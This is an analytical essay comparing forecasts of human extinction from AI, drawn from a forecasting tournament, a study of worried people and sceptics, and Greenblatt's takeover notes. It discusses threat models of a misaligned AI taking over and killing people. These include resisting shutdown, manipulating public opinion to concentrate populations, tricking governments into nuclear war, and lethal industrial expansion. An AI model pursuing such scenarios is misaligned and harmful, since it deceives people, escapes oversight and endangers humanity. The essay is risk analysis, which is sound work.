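Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that an AI catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone, which is about 18 percent for the superforecasters and 25 percent for the experts (own arithmetic). The method is crude, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. Still, the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, which the experts thought almost six times as likely as the superforecasters did. The experts' estimate of the chance that extinction would follow was only about 1.4 times as high.

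Superforecasters also thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, at 4 percent. But by their figures, only one or two nuclear catastrophes in a hundred would cause extinction, defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, compared with nearly one in five AI catastrophes. Although superforecasters were the group less worried about AI, they seem to have expected an AI catastrophe to kill people who would survive a nuclear one.

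### The reasons the teams gave

One team reported that its members' most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. They argued that tracking down so many people would take enormous resources, so an AI would have to be aiming at extinction. Another team cited people's ingenuity, their record of adapting to massive changes, and their spread over isolated places. A participant pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 in uncontacted tribes. The tribes alone have twice as many people as the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors.

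Several teams doubted that an AI would have any reason to target such people. One thought that even an AI devoted to making paperclips would be unlikely to search every jungle village for raw materials, and that an AI trying to avoid shutdown would not see the villagers as a threat. Another compared remote communities to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate. A third argued that humanity would survive the worst possible bioweapon if a single tribe fully isolated itself. That may be literally true, but the tournament's rule would still have counted the survival of only a few hundred people as extinction.

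Forecasters who gave higher numbers replied that an AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet. It might kill people to remove a threat, or as a side effect of using something they depend on. One team imagined an AI that lowered the oxygen level of the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. This scenario is a good answer to the paperclip argument, since such an AI would kill the villagers without looking for them. It doesn't answer the raccoon argument, which concerns deliberate removal, but that argument has a different weakness, because villagers' descendants, unlike raccoons', might one day build computers.

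The low forecasts seem to have depended mostly on where people live and how little an AI would gain by going there. These forecasters said much less about what people could learn to eat or build.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported on the tournament's first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the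 actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

There is little evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were at least as far off on clean hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual participants in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risks. The mistakes about AI are a reason to expect powerful systems sooner than the superforecasters did, but they aren't evidence about whether such a system would go to the trouble of removing the people of a remote village in New Guinea.

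A survey after the tournament helps to separate the two issues, because it asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had previously given a median of 0.225 percent to extinction from AI by 2100. Under the survey's assumption, their median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1 percent, while the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The survey's question set no 5,000-person threshold and did not say that AI had to be the cause. So a superforecaster who accepted the experts' dates would still have put extinction at a sixth of the experts' figure. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters' median was 3 percent and the experts' was 7.

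### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find out why the groups disagreed. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Unlike the tournament's rule, this definition would not count it as a catastrophe if only 4,000 people survived but their descendants recovered within that time.

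After eight weeks of calls and written debate, the worried group's median had fallen from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain much of the gap. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited new attention from governments and the public, and one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would fall short of it.

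Rosenberg and colleagues name four main disagreements, one of which is over how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone. That disagreement was partly about remote places. One sceptic noted that about three-quarters of the people of Papua New Guinea, more than seven million, live in rural areas at a subsistence level. Another suggested Iqaluit, a town in the Canadian Arctic that people can reach only by air or sea. New Guinea is the better example, because much of Iqaluit's food arrives the same way. A third sceptic thought that any change to the environment would have to come extremely fast to kill everyone, since people would not sit still and die.

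One worried participant made the unusual argument that people might not stay scattered. On this view, an AI would first spend years producing rapid economic growth and winning public favour. It would then use its popularity to support development that left very few people in hard-to-reach places, and it would keep excellent records of where they lived. People have been leaving remote villages for cities for generations without any AI encouraging them, so this seems more plausible than a sudden global hunt. If it happened, the number of people in remote places today would overstate the number left there when the AI acted. Another worried participant thought that a very advanced civilisation that didn't care about the consequences could cause extinction with few resources, using something like a small laboratory.

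The study also allows a test of how much survivors matter to the disagreement. If the two sides disagreed only about whether a few people would survive, they should have given similar answers about mass death. Rosenberg's team asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group said 32 percent and the sceptics 1 percent. The researchers concluded that the disagreement was about more than whether a small number of people would survive.

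Part of the disagreement is still about survivors. The worried group's figure for existential catastrophe was about 63 percent of its figure for mass death, while the sceptics' was 12 percent of theirs (own arithmetic). The groups therefore differed by a factor of 32 on whether mass death would happen and by a factor of about five on what would follow. One worried participant argued that mass death would easily lead to existential catastrophe, because an AI misaligned enough to kill 60 percent of people would probably not care enough to spare the rest, and would have the same reasons to take their resources or stop their resistance.

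In a separate survey, the worried group gave a 12 percent chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 and a 3 percent chance that it would do so unintentionally. The sceptics gave 0.02 and 0.01 percent. If the worried group is right, about four-fifths of the danger from AI's own actions comes from deliberate killing, which food and shelter do least to prevent. Soares and MIRI expect an indifferent AI's industry to kill everyone anyway, so they would presumably put more weight on unintentional extinction.

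The sceptics might change their minds, though theoretical arguments seldom persuaded them. The questions they found most informative tended to be about new lethal technologies and AIs caught seeking power in harmful ways. A weapon that could clearly reach every island would presumably sway them more than any argument about what a superintelligence might invent.

### Agreement over a thousand years

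The two groups' answers were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. The outcomes, all caused by AI, were human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

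| When the first such outcome happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The figures are medians for each row, so they need not add up to 100. In the last row, the worried group puts the chance of some bad outcome within the thousand years at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent.

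The sceptics thought AI would take a long time to become dominant. Their median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. They expected that some important jobs would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might decline to use powerful systems widely. In the centuries before 2450, people would be living in ordinary towns, with no need to hide or grow food in the dark. The sceptics weren't predicting that people would hold out for centuries after a disaster, so their late date doesn't support the view that adaptability only delays people's deaths.

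The wider set of outcomes also includes several that leave most people alive, so two groups could agree on a 30 or 40 percent chance of at least one of these outcomes and still disagree completely about extinction. One future that sceptics took seriously is close to the opposite of delay, because humanity recovers from a collapse that AI causes through war, mass death or economic disaster, and then either controls AI or doesn't build it again. A forecast that bore on delay would have to cover how long survivors would last after most people had died, not when the deaths would begin.

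### Adding up the deaths from a takeover

In the Redwood Research notes from September 2025, Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent and the expected share of people who die at about 50 percent.

| Cause | Effect on most people | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction die | 15% |
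| The takeover itself | 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| Hostile motives | 8% chance that many die | 4% |

The takeover figures apply only if industry has not already killed everyone. An AI has hostile motives if it actively wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Because people feature heavily in an AI's training, it might end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that thought its goals through would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people now alive.

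The industrial figure starts from his 70 percent chance that an AI cares slightly about people and that this is enough to save them. He raised that slightly to account for a 30 percent chance that the AI cares much more than slightly, and again for AIs that do not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industry kills a high fraction of people. In three-fifths of those cases it kills everyone, which is close to the worried group's ratio in the 2023 study.

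If the three causes are independent, the chance that none of them kills everyone is

0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 0.78

so the chance of extinction is about 22 percent, near his rounded 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he thinks about 35 percent of people die from all causes together. Average deaths are therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

On these figures, everyone dies in a quarter of takeovers, and an average of about a third of people die in the rest. The 50 percent average therefore does not mean that about half of humanity would probably die.

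In the comments, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity to about 35 percent, and of something effectively like extinction to about 25 percent. He gave no new total. If the 25 percent refers to industry alone, as his wording suggests, replacing the old 15 percent with it raises the total chance of extinction from about 22 to about 32 percent (own arithmetic).

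He also split the chance that an AI has a sufficient motive to spare people into two parts. He thought it about 35 percent likely that an AI would itself care enough to give up more than a ten-billionth of its resources, and 75 percent likely that trade would give it a sufficient reason, provided the AI took such distant trades seriously and nobody offered more for some other outcome. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one holds would be about 84 percent. But he agreed that they are correlated, because a world in which kindness comes naturally to AIs is also one with more beings willing to trade for human survival, so the true figure would be lower.

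One commenter put the odds of survival far lower. The commenter thought trade was at most 50 percent likely to save people from something like death, and only general uncertainty kept that estimate above 1 percent. Kindness was at most 25 percent likely to save them, and probably much less. Even at both upper limits, industry would kill people in at least 37 percent of takeovers. If trade worked 5 percent of the time and kindness 10 percent, which are invented figures but closer to what the commenter seemed to believe, industry would kill people in about 85 percent. The two forecasters were looking at the same facts about cosmic resources, and nearly all of their disagreement comes from how they imagine an AI's values.

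Another commenter expected more deaths from the takeover itself, because tricking governments into a nuclear war might be the quickest way to win. An AI would need only enough surviving robots, power and factories to rebuild, and would have more reason to take that risk if it feared that a rival AI would strike first. Greenblatt answered that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of people.

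### Where endurance could change the estimate

Human endurance could help much more against some of Greenblatt's three causes of death than others. It could help most in the takeover itself, where people die from war, disease and broken supply chains, and an AI may have little reason to destroy the last villages. It could do almost nothing against an AI that wanted people dead, since the AI would look for survivors.

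It is less clear whether adaptability matters when the threat is an AI's industrial expansion. If the AI has no motive to spare anyone, endurance only delays extinction. Greenblatt counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years, so his figure would exclude a case in which people lasted 400 years and then died out. Endurance could save people permanently if the AI cares about them slightly but is in a hurry or in a race, because it would make them easier to rescue.

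Suppose, as an invented example, that better preparation saved somebody in half of the takeovers that would otherwise kill everyone directly, and in a third of the industrial extinctions. The chance of extinction directly from a takeover would fall from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the chance of industrial extinction from 15 to 10 percent, while the 4 percent for hostile motives would stay the same. The total chance of extinction would drop from about 22 to about 16 percent. If instead every AI could be relied on to keep people alive through its expansion, the industrial figure would fall to zero and the total to about 9 percent, even without better preparation.

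Preparation could save far more lives in the takeovers that would leave survivors even without it. Those takeovers account for about 26 of the 51 percentage points of average deaths. If stored food, clean air and working local power prevented a third of those deaths, they would save about 9 percent of humanity, or some 700 million people, whom a forecast of extinction alone would not count.

### How far to trust the numbers

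Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He doubts that most people should act differently if extinction after a takeover is 90 percent likely rather than 10 percent, because people would lose control of the future either way. In one comment he estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that an AI would be kind enough to want people alive, and in another about a 35 percent chance that it would care enough to spend resources on keeping them alive. The two questions differ a little, but the 15-point gap is as large as several of the effects he was trying to measure. One reader wondered whether people can know too little to give a number at all.

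Large surveys have a similar problem. When researchers asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer ranged from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million, depending on the wording of the question and the example probabilities shown. The tournament's materials on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5 percent. One participant, who had put extinction from AI at 22 percent, suspected that others had treated published figures of 5 to 10 percent as the most extreme respectable opinion. Participants also complained about careless answers, including some that rated an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050.

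The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say. Those who did this well tended to give lower risk estimates. They may have had better judgement in general, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. That community is fairly small and its members often discuss such questions with one another, so familiarity with each other's views may explain the advantage.

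*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is often the wrong tool here, because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance and very little from chance. It gives the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star, three sides might have one, and two do not. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one side certainly has one, and could be as high as 4/6, because three more might. Mathematicians call the lower figure belief and the upper one plausibility.

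Greenblatt's industrial estimate can be put in the same form. The evidence that unlimited industrial growth would make Earth unlivable is much stronger than the evidence for any claim about whether the AI would spare anyone. Someone who knew nothing about the AI's motives could only say that the chance of extinction from industry is between almost zero and almost one. Greenblatt's 15 percent and the commenter's much higher figure both fall within that range, and food, bunkers and remote islands would narrow it very little.
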